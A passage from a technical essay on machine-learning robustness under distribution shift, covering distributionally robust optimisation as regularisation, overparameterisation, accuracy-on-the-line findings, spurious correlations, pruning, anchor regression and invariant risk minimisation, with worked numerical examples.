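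In the second row, every input can change by 0.1 at once. In the third, the changes to all the inputs can total 0.1, and the most harmful change puts all of it on the input with the largest coefficient. The norm in the penalty is the dual of the norm that measures distance, so a modeller who chooses the lasso over ridge also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, which populations count as near.

For squared error, the Wasserstein ball must be of order 2. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, study conditions under which the worst mean squared error equals (√(training mean squared error) + α × norm)². With straight-line distance, a training mean squared error of 4, a coefficient norm of 5 and α = 0.1, this is (2 + 0.5)² = 6.25. This is the earlier least-squares formula in another form, with ρ = α√m. With m = 10,000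 cases, α = 0.1 corresponds to ρ = 10.

For neural networks and other curved models the match is usually only approximate. Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, give the expansion for a small radius:

worst average loss ≈ average training loss + α × (a summary of the loss gradients)

The gradient at each training case measures how quickly the loss changes as the inputs move. The penalty uses the average gradient size if no case may move further than α, the root mean square for order 2, and the largest gradient size for order 1. It penalises sensitivity to the inputs rather than the size of the network's weights, so the argument supports weight decay in a deep network only indirectly.

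The approximation gets worse as the radius grows. Suppose a single case at x = 1 has loss x² and may move by up to α. The true worst loss is (1 + α)², and the approximation is 1 + 2α. At α = 0.1 the two are 1.21 and 1.20, but at α = 3 they are 16 and 7. Wu and colleagues show that even for linear rules, only certain loss functions give an exact match.

### Noise that acts as a penalty

Modellers can also simplify a model without writing down a penalty, by adding random noise to the training inputs. For a linear rule and squared error, the effect is exactly that of ridge. Suppose each input receives independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The noise changes the prediction by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ² Σbⱼ², so

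expected squared error with noise = squared error without noise + σ² Σbⱼ²

With b = (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, the added term is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. For a nonlinear model, the same calculation shows that the added term is approximately a penalty on the squared gradient. Bishop published this analysis in 1995.

Random noise does much less damage than a worst-case change of the same size. In this example, the noise moves cases by a root-mean-square distance of 0.14 and raises the mean squared error from 4 to 4.25. The worst change within an order-2 ball of that radius would raise it to 7.33 by pushing every prediction further in the direction of its existing error.

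Ridge is the right remedy if the new population has this kind of noise. Suppose the outcome is twice the input, the input has variance 1, and a hospital replaces its measuring device with one that adds noise of variance 0.25. The unpenalised coefficient of 2 now has an expected squared error of 4 × 0.25 = 1. Ridge with λ = 0.25 would have given a coefficient of 1.6, with an error of 0.16 from shrinkage plus 0.64 from noise, or 0.80 in total. If the hospital had kept the old device, the same penalty would have raised the error from zero to 0.16.

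### Directions that a penalty leaves uncovered

The hospital's penalty works because it acts on the input that becomes noisy. In *The Matching Principle*, a single-author preprint, Rajput (2026) asks what happens when the penalty and the change affect different inputs, or different combinations of inputs. The main theorems are about linear models, and the work excludes changes that alter the label.

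In its simplest setting, v is the list of coefficients that training without a penalty would produce, and w is the list that remains after penalised training. If the penalty acts on each input with its own weight, the coefficient for input j becomes

wⱼ = vⱼ / (1 + 2λ × penalty weight on input j)

Rajput measures the harm from a population change by the drift, the average squared change in the prediction when the inputs move and the outcome stays the same. As the penalty strength λ grows, the coefficients of penalised inputs shrink to zero, while those of unpenalised inputs don't change. If the population moves in a direction that the penalty doesn't cover, the drift can therefore stay above some positive level however large λ becomes.

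If v = (0.6, 0.8) and only the second input moves, by an amount with mean zero and mean square 1, the drift without a penalty is 0.8² = 0.64. Penalising only the first input leaves the drift at 0.64 for every λ, while penalising only the second reduces it to 0.16 at λ = 0.5 and eventually to zero as λ grows.

A modeller who doesn't know which inputs will move can penalise them all equally, as ridge does. If every input has penalty weight c and the initial drift is D₀, then

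drift = D₀ / (1 + 2λc)²

The drift always falls towards zero as λ grows, whichever inputs shift. Rajput therefore recommends the even penalty as the default. But the drift falls because the penalty shrinks all the coefficients, including the useful ones, and a model that ignores its inputs has no drift.

The cost is easy to calculate if v is the true relation, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the movement is independent of them. The error in the new population, beyond unavoidable noise, is then the drift plus the error due to shrinkage:

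| λc | Share of each coefficient left | Drift | Error from shrinkage | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.32 | 61% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 4.5 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| no limit | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A moderate penalty cuts the total error from 0.64 to 0.39. Once λc passes about 1.8, the penalised model does worse than the unpenalised one, although its drift is much lower. Penalising only the second input would cut the error to 0.32, so it helps to know what will change. Deleting that input would remove all the drift but leave an error of 0.64, the same as with no penalty.

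Rajput's experiments with neural networks only partly support the theory. In one, the networks classified small pictures of clothing after noise had been added to the test images along 16 chosen directions. Accuracy averaged 39.9% with no protection, 44.1% with protection in the wrong directions, 65.5% with even protection and 75.8% with protection in the right directions. The theory predicts this order, but this version used exact knowledge of the noisy directions to block them outright. When Rajput tested an actual penalty in training, accuracy averaged 44.0% with no penalty, 61.8% with a penalty in the wrong directions, 61.6% with an even penalty and 64.6% with a penalty in the right directions. A penalty helped, but its direction hardly mattered. Rajput notes that the predicted floor need not appear at moderate penalty strengths.

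The preprint also compares a penalty with none on 15 measures across seven domains, and the penalty does better on all of them. But the type of penalty varies between tests, and only three of the 15 results come from the even penalty. One of those three measures accuracy under the worst of several shifts, which the even penalty raised from 62.5% to 69.2%. Virtual adversarial training, which trains a network to resist small input changes chosen for their effect on its predictions, reached 81.7%.

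### Small balls and large changes

The main objection to this case for penalties is that the guarantees cover a ball around the training data, while real population changes may be large and follow a pattern. In much of the theory, the ball is meant to cover only the gap between a sample and the population it came from. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) describes radii that shrink to zero as the sample grows. Wu and colleagues derive guarantees with a radius proportional to 1/√N for N cases, so 100 times as many cases shrink the radius to a tenth of its size. A shrinking radius makes sense for protection against overfitting, but more data from the old population doesn't reduce the difference between that population and the new one.

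Some changes lie outside the ball at any radius. The exact result for classifiers assumes every label stays fixed, so every distribution in the ball has the same outcome frequencies as the training sample. A ball around the Duke breast-mass data therefore can't contain the Emory data, where a smaller share of the masses was malignant. The ball does include some concept shift, because changing a case's inputs while keeping its label changes the relation between the two. But it doesn't include the shift that occurs when a lender relabels the same borrowers under a new definition of default.

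A radius large enough to cover a large change also protects against too many other changes. A simplified version of the bird task, for example, has two inputs, scenery and a shape detector, each coded +1 for signs of a waterbird and −1 for signs of a landbird. The scenery agrees with the label in 95% of training images, and the shape detector agrees in 94%. In the new population, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, while the shape detector works as before. Turning the training population into the new one requires changing the scenery in 45% of the images. Each change moves the scenery input by 2 units, so the distance between the populations is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9.

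Suppose the modeller uses the lasso with a penalty strength of 0.9, which covers every population at that distance. The loss is the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the label times the score, or zero if that is negative. Giving the scenery a small coefficient β reduces the average training loss by (0.95 − 0.05)β = 0.9β, which equals the penalty. Giving the shape detector the same coefficient reduces the loss by only 0.88β, which is less than the penalty. No rule does better than one that ignores both inputs, even though the shape detector alone would be wrong in only 6% of cases in either population. The penalty is the same for both inputs because the ball also contains populations in which the shape detector fails as often as the scenery changes.

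Defenders of the approach can reply that the modeller can choose a different set. If only the scenery can change, the modeller can exclude changes in the shape input from the set. The penalty is then 0.9 times the size of the scenery coefficient, and the shape coefficient is not penalised. The best rule uses the shape alone and is wrong in 6% of cases, wherever the birds appear.

Researchers have proposed several redesigns of this kind:

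- Xu and colleagues allow limits that link the inputs, such as a rule that at most k of them can go wrong at once. This avoids preparing for the failure of every input together.
- Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe a set in which up to a fixed number of training labels may be wrong. With uncertain labels, Gao and colleagues note, the worst case for a classifier no longer reduces to a simple norm penalty, but it can still be a problem that computers solve efficiently.
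- Fonseca and Junca let the modeller name adverse scenarios and penalise the loss gradients there. When they used data from past financial crises to choose an investment portfolio, its extreme losses on new data were smaller.

Training for the worst case over known groups is another redesign, in which the set consists of changes in the groups' shares.

The reply is mathematically sound, but each redesign needs information that the training data may not contain. The modeller has to know that scenery will change and shape won't, or that the next crisis will resemble an earlier one. Fonseca and Junca acknowledge that the right radius, order and distance are rarely obvious in advance. Without that knowledge, an even penalty is a reasonable precaution against small disturbances in any direction, such as a noisier measuring device. It protects much less against a large change in one input, because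 a penalty strong enough to protect against that change may also remove the inputs that would have stayed reliable.

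## The case for larger models

Some researchers argue that larger models, trained on more varied data, make fewer errors than small ones in both the old population and the new. They reject the idea that complexity makes a model fail in a new population. If they are right, a developer who simplifies a model as a precaution loses accuracy in both populations. They draw on a theorem about covariate shift and an experiment with thousands of image classifiers.

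### Hard and easy shifts

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, begin with ordinary linear regression. They split the inputs into uncorrelated directions, each a weighted combination of the inputs. Let tᵢ be the variance along direction i in the training population and rᵢ the variance along it in the new one. With m training cases, d inputs and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error in the new population, beyond unavoidable noise, is

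σ² × d/(m − d − 1) × the average of rᵢ/tᵢ

A model learns little about a direction along which the training cases hardly vary, and this leads to larger prediction errors if the new cases vary a lot along it. For instance, a bank whose past applicants were all about the same age has little evidence about the effect of age.

Suppose a third of the directions have a training variance of 2 and the rest have 0.5, so that the average is 1. Without a shift, the ratio of test to training variance is 1 in every direction. If the test variances are instead 1/3 and 4/3, their average is still 1, but the error rises by 83%. If they are 8/3 and 1/6, the average is again 1, but the error falls by a third.

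Tripuraneni and colleagues call a covariate shift hard if the ratio rᵢ/tᵢ never rises as tᵢ rises and the total variance is at least as large as before. The shift is easy if the ratio never falls as tᵢ rises and the total variance is no larger. Many shifts are neither, because they add variation in some well-explored directions and some little-explored ones.

### Why extra parameters can help

In linear regression one can't add parameters without adding inputs, so Tripuraneni and colleagues turn to random feature regression, which works in three steps:

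1. Multiply the inputs by a table of random weights to get N weighted sums. Training never changes these weights.
2. Pass each sum through a fixed curve, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the random features.
3. Predict the outcome from a weighted sum of the features. Training sets only these last weights, with or without a ridge penalty.

This is a neural network with one untrained hidden layer. It is overparameterised when N exceeds m. The theory gives its exact error in the limit where N, m and the number of inputs grow in proportion. Simulations with 512 inputs agreed well with the theory.

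For an overparameterised model with no ridge penalty, the formula simplifies to

error = A + B × m/(N − m)

where A and B depend on the population but not on N. The table uses invented values: A = 0.10 and B = 0.05 in the training population, and A = 0.25 and B = 0.10 in the new one.

| Features per training case | Error, training population | Error, new population | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
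| 1.1 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0.105 | 0.26 | 0.155 |
| no limit | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Adding features lowers both errors and the difference between them, so the larger model does better on both the error reached and the rise in error. But adding more features never removes the last 0.15.

The second term, B × m/(N − m), is variance. Below N = m, adding features reduces the bias, but the variance climbs towards a peak at N = m, so a medium-sized model can do worse than a small one. At N = m, only one set of final weights fits every training case, and those weights may have to be huge to reproduce the noise. Above N = m, infinitely many sets fit, and the method picks the one with the smallest weights. These can still be huge when N is barely above m, but they shrink as N grows, so increasing N acts partly as an implicit ridge penalty.

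Both errors in the table depend on N through the same fraction, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. The new-population error is 0.05 plus twice the training-population error. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. When a shift is hard, a drop in the training-population error therefore comes with at least as large a drop in the new-population error.

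*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), a longer version of the paper, adds that the best penalty strength becomes the same for every covariate shift as N grows without limit. A modeller with a very large model would then have less need to guess how the population will change when choosing the penalty.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution and have the same overall scale in both populations. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that adding features can increase the bias if the scale changes. Their proof that the variance falls assumes no ridge penalty, though their calculations suggest that it also falls with a penalty.

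The most important assumption here is that the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in both populations. The theory also assumes that the true coefficients are drawn at random, with the same variance for every input. No input is an unstable feature, so the theory doesn't describe a network that classifies birds by the scenery behind them.

### Thousands of models on one line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for a similar relation in practice. They trained models on one population and plotted their accuracy on cases from another population against their accuracy on held-out cases from the first. They trained more than 3,000 models, including logistic regressions, nearest-neighbour rules, random forests and large neural networks, and ran 100,000 evaluations of these models and of versions saved during training.

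The plots use a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. On this scale, most of the plots were close to straight lines. R² in the table is the share of the variation in new-population accuracy that the line accounts for. The last row replaces accuracy with macro F1, a related score that averages over animal species.

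| Training population | New population | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in much the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | ImageNet-V2, a new set collected in much the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
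| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects with altered lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras in new places (models trained from scratch) | 0.536 | 63 |

In this experiment, Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation, training length and the number of training cases. On CIFAR-10, all of these changes moved models along the line relating accuracy in the old population to accuracy in the new one (R² = 0.99). Stronger regularisation therefore either improved accuracy in both populations or reduced it in both. Tripuraneni and colleagues cite an earlier finding that each percentage point gained on CIFAR-10 tends to bring a gain of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected test set. By the same relationship, a simplification that lowered accuracy by one point on the original test would lower it by about 1.7 points on the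 new one.

Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the same pattern for models that answer questions about a passage of text. The models' scores dropped when the passages came from sources other than Wikipedia, but their ranking often stayed the same. He concludes that sensitivity to population change is probably a property of the benchmark datasets, and that new algorithms won't easily fix it.

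### Why a line would appear

Miller and colleagues explain the line with an idealised example. The inputs of two classes form two round clouds in d dimensions, and a linear rule separates them with a boundary. Let z be the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary, divided by the cloud's standard deviation. The rule's accuracy on the probit scale then equals z.

In the new population, the original separation between the clouds shrinks or grows by a factor α, their spread changes by a factor γ, and their centres also move in a random direction. The new accuracy on the probit scale is

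(α/γ) × z + a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d

The remainder is small because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the direction the rule uses. Any rule fitted without knowledge of the direction of the change therefore falls near the same line.

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 95% becomes 87.5%, 90% becomes 81.5%, and 60% becomes 57%. The weakest rule's error rises the least, by 3 points, but it still makes the most mistakes.

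The explanation assumes that the change has nothing to do with the features that models rely on, so the line is likely to fail when the two are related. They are related in the bird photographs, where the background changes and the network relies on it. Miller and colleagues confirm in a simulation that the line breaks if an adversary picks the direction of the change to damage a particular rule.

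### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception among the real datasets is a set of tissue samples in which models had to detect breast cancer that had spread. The new population came from a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy in the old population scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% in the new one. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A developer who picked the best model on the old hospitals' data would have learned almost nothing about how accurate it would be at the new one.

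Random noise also weakened the relation. R² was only 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same variances and correlations as the images.

They reproduced this exception in a simulation with linear models. Some inputs had almost no noise in the training population, so a rule that weighted them heavily was accurate there. The new population added the same amount of noise to every input. Models with stronger ridge penalties did well after the change, while logistic regressions with a lasso penalty did not.

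A small invented example shows why ridge helps. Suppose the first input averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a noise variance of 1. The second input averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a noise variance of 0.01. The best rule in the training population gives the second input 20 times the weight of the first and is right 98.7% of the time. If the new population adds noise of variance 1 to both inputs, the rule's accuracy drops to 60%. A ridge penalty strong enough to make the two weights equal gives 88% accuracy in the training population and 76% in the new one.

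An even penalty works well for this kind of disturbance, as it did for the hospital's noisier measuring device. This exception doesn't show that simpler models work well after other changes. In the same example, if only the first input became noisier and the second kept its small variance, the unpenalised rule would still be better.

### What more varied data adds

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, more data from the old population moved models along the line, while data from elsewhere sometimes lifted them above it. Researchers say a model has effective robustness when its accuracy in a new population is higher than the line predicts from its accuracy in the old one.

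Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10 without further training, a procedure called zero-shot prediction. These networks lay above the line for models trained on CIFAR-10, and their accuracy differed less between the original and re-collected test sets. When the researchers fine-tuned such networks by training them further on CIFAR-10, the networks scored higher on both test sets but returned to the line.

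The effect of pretraining also depended on the task. For satellite images, it improved accuracy on both old and new images but left the linear relation between the two accuracies unchanged. For the wildlife cameras, it changed the relation. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's photographs show objects from many viewpoints, which would help with a camera in a new position but not with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead. If so, varied data help when they vary in the feature that will later change, such as viewpoint.

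Extra variety in the training data can also reduce accuracy in the old population. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training cases from a third population that resembled the new one, which raised accuracy in the new population but lowered it in the old one.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar result for two recent models that take both images and text, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Researchers fine-tuned both models on sets in which the share of pictures with misleading associations ranged from 0% to 100%, then tested them on types of association absent from those sets. As the share rose, accuracy on these unseen types also rose, so the models had learned something general about resisting misleading cues. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell. This test differs from that of Miller and colleagues, but it shows the two accuracies moving in opposite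 directions in models far larger than most of those on the original lines.

The choice of metric also affects whether researchers find a line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which applies the test to tabular data, notes that population changes often come with uneven class sizes, and that accuracy may not be sensitive enough to these. For example, if 95% of loans are good, a model that approves everybody is 95% accurate.

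### Memorising the rare cases

Large models have a weakness on datasets with rare groups. Developers who know the groups often give the rare ones more weight in training. In the bird photographs, giving each of the four groups the same total weight makes an image of a waterbird on land count about 21 times as much as an average image.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa and colleagues found that, with reweighting, smaller networks had much lower worst-group error than larger ones but higher average error.

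Memorisation can explain the result. Suppose, as in the simplified bird task, that scenery matches the label in 95% of the 4,795 training images and shape matches it in 94%, whatever the background. A small model that can use only one of these cues will rely on scenery if training weights every image equally. Weighting every group equally makes the model switch to shape, because scenery then matches the label only half the time, while shape still matches it 94% of the time.

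A large model can instead classify images by their scenery and memorise the roughly 240 in which the scenery misleads. It then makes no training errors in any group, so extra weight on the rare groups has little effect. The memorised exceptions don't help with new photographs, and the model labels a waterbird on land as a landbird. It could also classify by shape, but it would then have to memorise more exceptions, about 288.

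Defenders of large models have several possible replies:

- **Small models fail too.** Without reweighting, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group error at every size. A small network did better only when someone had identified the rare groups and raised their weight.
- **A penalty can restrain a large network.** The 2020 paper recalls that methods which favour rare groups, such as Group DRO (training on whichever group currently has the highest loss), worked on strongly regularised networks and failed on standard ones that could reach zero training error. This defends large networks, but only by accepting that they need regularisation.
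- **Better data remove the incentive.** If the four groups were equally common among the 4,795 images, following scenery would leave about 2,400 exceptions to memorise, while following shape would still leave 288. But somebody would have to find many more waterbirds on land.

The problem also seems to require a strong misleading association, not just a small or difficult group. In the satellite data, Miller and colleagues scored models on the worst region and still found an almost straight line. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting a model's accuracy in a new population, the methods failed on datasets whose groups combined a label with a strongly associated but misleading attribute. When the groups were categories of object, the rank correlations for five of the methods averaged between 0.64 and 0.79.

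The theorem and the bird experiments don't contradict each other. Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse average error when every input's relation to the outcome stays the same, while Sagawa and colleagues measure error in the group for which one input's relation reverses. A developer needs to know which situation the expected change resembles before using either result to choose a model's size.

### Staying close to a pretrained model

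Fine-tuning offers a compromise between large models and simple ones. A developer keeps the capacity of a large pretrained model but limits how far the new training data can pull it from its starting point. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights and θ₁ the weights after ordinary fine-tuning. There are three common ways to set the limit:

- **A penalty towards the starting weights** adds λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training error. It works like ridge, except that the weights shrink towards θ₀ instead of zero.
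- **A low-rank update** freezes each table of weights and adds the product of two thin tables to it. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an update of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. This restricts the form of the change but not its size.
- **Weight averaging** lets fine-tuning run freely and then uses (1 − a) θ₀ + a θ₁, with a between 0 and 1.

Penalising changes to the weights can give the same result as averaging the old weights, θ₀, with the new ones, θ₁. If the training error rises equally fast in every direction away from θ₁, as ‖θ − θ₁‖², the penalised solution is (θ₁ + λθ₀)/(1 + λ), which is the midpoint when λ = 1. In a real network, error rises faster in some directions than in others, so the penalty holds back some weights more than others, whereas averaging moves them all back by the same proportion.

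The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, a family of models trained on a very large collection of images and captions. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) note that CLIP has effective robustness on many changed versions of ImageNet without fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy there but reduced its effective robustness. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning also improved accuracy on ImageNet, without this loss of robustness.

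Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared 33 such averages, made from three CLIP models with different mixes of old and new weights, with 28 standard ImageNet models. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on the changed images much less well for the CLIP models than for the standard ones. The researchers also altered the strength of the patterns in an image while keeping their positions, which preserved the outlines of objects. The steadiness of a model's predictions under this alteration was a better predictor of that accuracy, with an R² often of 0.9 or more. This suggests that the averaged models were robust because of what they had learned about images in pretraining, not because of simplicity itself.

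Ordinary weight decay is a less suitable restraint because it pulls the weights towards zero, which does not preserve pretrained knowledge. Miller and colleagues varied it while fine-tuning networks on the wildlife camera images. Among networks with equal scores at the old sites, those trained with some weight decay tended to score higher at new sites, meaning they had greater effective robustness. However, the networks with the highest scores at both old and new sites used no weight decay.

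All three restraints rely on the pretrained model being better suited to the new population than the fine-tuning data is. If the pretrained model already recognised waterbirds by their scenery, a penalty for moving away from its weights would help preserve that mistake.

### Pruning

Pruning simplifies a large network by deleting many of its weights. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested six pruning methods on three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights. They measured accuracy on the newly collected photographs of CIFAR-10.1 and on images with artificial defects such as blur, fog and noise.

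The effect of pruning depended on the kind of change to the images. Some changes, such as altered brightness, affect broad areas of an image, and the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 is also mostly of this kind. For these changes, accuracy on ordinary images usually predicted accuracy on the changed ones, whatever the pruning method, so a pruned network that had lost accuracy on the original test was likely to lose it on the new one too.

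For fine-grained defects such as pixel noise, the relation did not hold. One family of pruning methods searches a randomly initialised network for a smaller network that already works, without training the weights. Networks pruned in this way were more robust to fine-grained noise, and some that were less accurate on ordinary images were more accurate on noisy ones. Other combinations of method and network did not show the same benefit. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had set out to explain earlier findings that pruning could improve or harm robustness, depending on the method and the network.

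They also checked whether robust networks were simply less sensitive to small changes in their inputs, which is the property to aim for under the theory of bounded changes. Sensitivity rarely predicted accuracy on changed images well. It was a useful predictor mainly for one family of pruning methods, on defects of intermediate fineness such as blur.

Pruning can make a network worse on rare cases while barely changing its average accuracy, a concern that Hooker and colleagues raised in a 2019 study of what compressed networks forget. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the bird photographs. If a pruned network got all of them wrong and classified the other birds as well as before, its average accuracy on a similar set of new photographs would fall by at most 1.2 points, and a developer might accept that in exchange for a much smaller model. In a new population where half of the birds were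 waterbirds on land, the same network would be wrong at least half the time.

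## The case for telling the learner what varies

Other researchers think that neither small models nor large ones can solve the problem alone, because the training data may not show what will change. On this view, somebody has to supply that information. It can come from several environments (settings such as hospitals, years or laboratories, with each case's setting recorded), from group labels, or from cases in the new population. Penalties can help a model use the information, but they can't replace it.

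### Two futures for one training set

Suppose every waterbird in a set of photographs appears against water and every landbird against land. One user wants a model that names the bird, and another wants one that names the habitat. Both would label every training photograph the same way, so any training method gives them the same model. When they later photograph waterbirds on land, the right answer for one user is the wrong answer for the other, so the model is wrong for one of them on every such photograph. More photographs of the old kind don't prevent this, and neither does a penalty, because it depends only on the model and the training data, which are the same for both users.

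Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, simulate a version with numbers. Their outcome is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is an input that causes the outcome, r is a list of other inputs, and s = 1 in the training population. In the new population s is either still 1 or has flipped to −1. A linear rule that uses all the inputs does better in the first case, and a rule that uses x alone does better in the second.

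Suppose that r is a single input, that b = 1, and that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. With plenty of data, the rule that uses both inputs has an avoidable squared error of 0 if s stays at 1 and 4 if s flips. The rule that drops r has an avoidable error of 1 in either case. If s flips with probability p, the modeller minimises the expected error by multiplying the coefficient of r by 1 − 2p. The best coefficient is 0.8 at p = 10% and zero at p = 50%.

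So the coefficient of r should shrink somewhat whenever a flip is possible. But the training data contain no information about p, and the coefficient of x shouldn't shrink at all. Ridge with λ = 0.25 would reduce the coefficient of r to 0.8, but it would also reduce the coefficient of x by a fifth, which adds error whether or not the flip happens.

Unlabelled cases from the new population wouldn't help here, because x and r have the same distribution whether or not s has flipped. They do help when the mix of inputs changes, since a developer can then see which kinds of case are becoming more common. Training data from several environments would help if s had differed between them.

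### Anchor regression

In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) use differences between environments to decide what to penalise. An anchor is a variable that records where a case came from, such as the hospital or laboratory batch, and is not influenced by any of the other variables. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) gives a medical reason for using one. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and this effect should be the same in every hospital. Doctors give them to severely ill patients, so the drugs are also associated with a higher death rate, but how strongly depends on treatment policy and can differ between hospitals.

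For a linear rule with coefficients b, let the residual be y − xb, with every variable measured from its overall mean. When the anchor is a category such as a hospital, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the average residual in each environment.
2. Split each case's residual into that average and the remainder.
3. Choose b to minimise

mean of (remainder)² + γ × mean of (environment's average residual)²

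If the anchor is a number, the method uses the best linear prediction of the residual from the anchor instead of each environment's average residual. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. At γ = 0, it ignores differences between the environments' averages. As γ grows, the average residual in every environment moves closer to zero, but the overall error increases.

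Like the penalties for bounded changes, this one corresponds to a worst case over a set of populations. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that the inputs, the outcome and any hidden variables are linear functions of one another, plus noise, plus a shift MA. A is the anchor, and the table M holds its direct effect on each variable. A new population replaces MA with some other shift v. The penalised loss then equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts in the set

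vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

The symbol ⪯ means that, in every direction, the squared shift is at most γ times the mean squared shift that the anchor produced in training. The formula holds because, in a linear system, the residual is a noise term plus a weighted sum of the shifts. The squared error is therefore the noise variance plus the square of that sum, and the largest value of that square within the set equals the formula's second term.

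In one of their examples, the anchor moves x up or down by 1, and a hidden variable h raises both x and y:

x = anchor + h + noise, y = x + 2h + noise

The causal coefficient of x is 1, but least squares gives 1.67 because x also carries information about h. The mean squared errors below follow from these equations, with every noise variance equal to 1.

| γ | Coefficient of x | Error, no shift in x | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 5 |
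|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| no limit (causal coefficient) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The rule for γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case error for shifts of up to √5, or about 2.2. The causal coefficient gives the same error whatever happens to x, but it is better only when the shift exceeds about 3.5.

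In this table, protecting against shifts makes the coefficient smaller, as ridge would, but only because h raises y in this example. If h lowered y instead, so that y = x − 2h + noise, least squares would give a coefficient of 0.33 and anchor regression with γ = 5 would give 0.71. For a shift of √5, the error would be 5.4 with least squares and 4.4 with anchor regression. A ridge penalty that halved the least-squares coefficient would raise the error to 6.5. Differences between the environments show which way the coefficient should move, whereas a penalty on large coefficients shrinks it in either case.

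The guarantee covers only directions in which the training environments already differ, so data from hospitals with identical equipment offer no protection against new equipment. It covers shifts in the variables but not changes in the relations between them, such as the sign flip in the simulation by Machlanski and colleagues. The modeller still has to choose γ, which means guessing how much larger future shifts will be than past ones.

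### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 for models that learn their own features from images or other raw data. IRM is meant to find features for which the same final rule is the best possible in every training environment. A background that predicts the label strongly in one set of photographs and weakly in another would fail this test, because the best weight on it would differ between the two sets.

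Checking this condition exactly is hard, so the practical version uses a penalty. Let Φ be the model's prediction and multiply it by a number w. If the prediction is already right for environment e, no value of w other than 1 reduces the error there, and the slope of the error at w = 1 is zero. IRM therefore minimises the following sum over the environments:

error in e + λ × (slope of the error in e with respect to w, at w = 1)²

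For example, suppose the correct coefficient of an unstable input r is 1 in one hospital and 0.6 in another, and r has variance 1. Pooling the data gives a coefficient of 0.8. With squared error, the slope is −0.32 in the first hospital and +0.32 in the second, so the penalty is about 0.2λ. A stable input has the same correct coefficient in both hospitals and adds nothing to the penalty. As λ grows, the model drops r and keeps the stable input.

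The penalty can fail with just two unstable inputs if there are only two hospitals. For example, the correct coefficients might be 1 and 0.6 in the first hospital and 0.6 and 1 in the second, for uncorrelated inputs with variance 1. The rule 0.8(r₁ + r₂) has a slope of zero in both, because it overrates one input exactly as much as it underrates the other. IRM keeps the rule because it lowers the training error without adding to the penalty. In a new hospital where neither input predicts anything, the rule would add 1.28 to the squared error. In a third training hospital with coefficients of, for instance, 0.2 and 0.4, the slope would not be zero, so the rule would be penalised.

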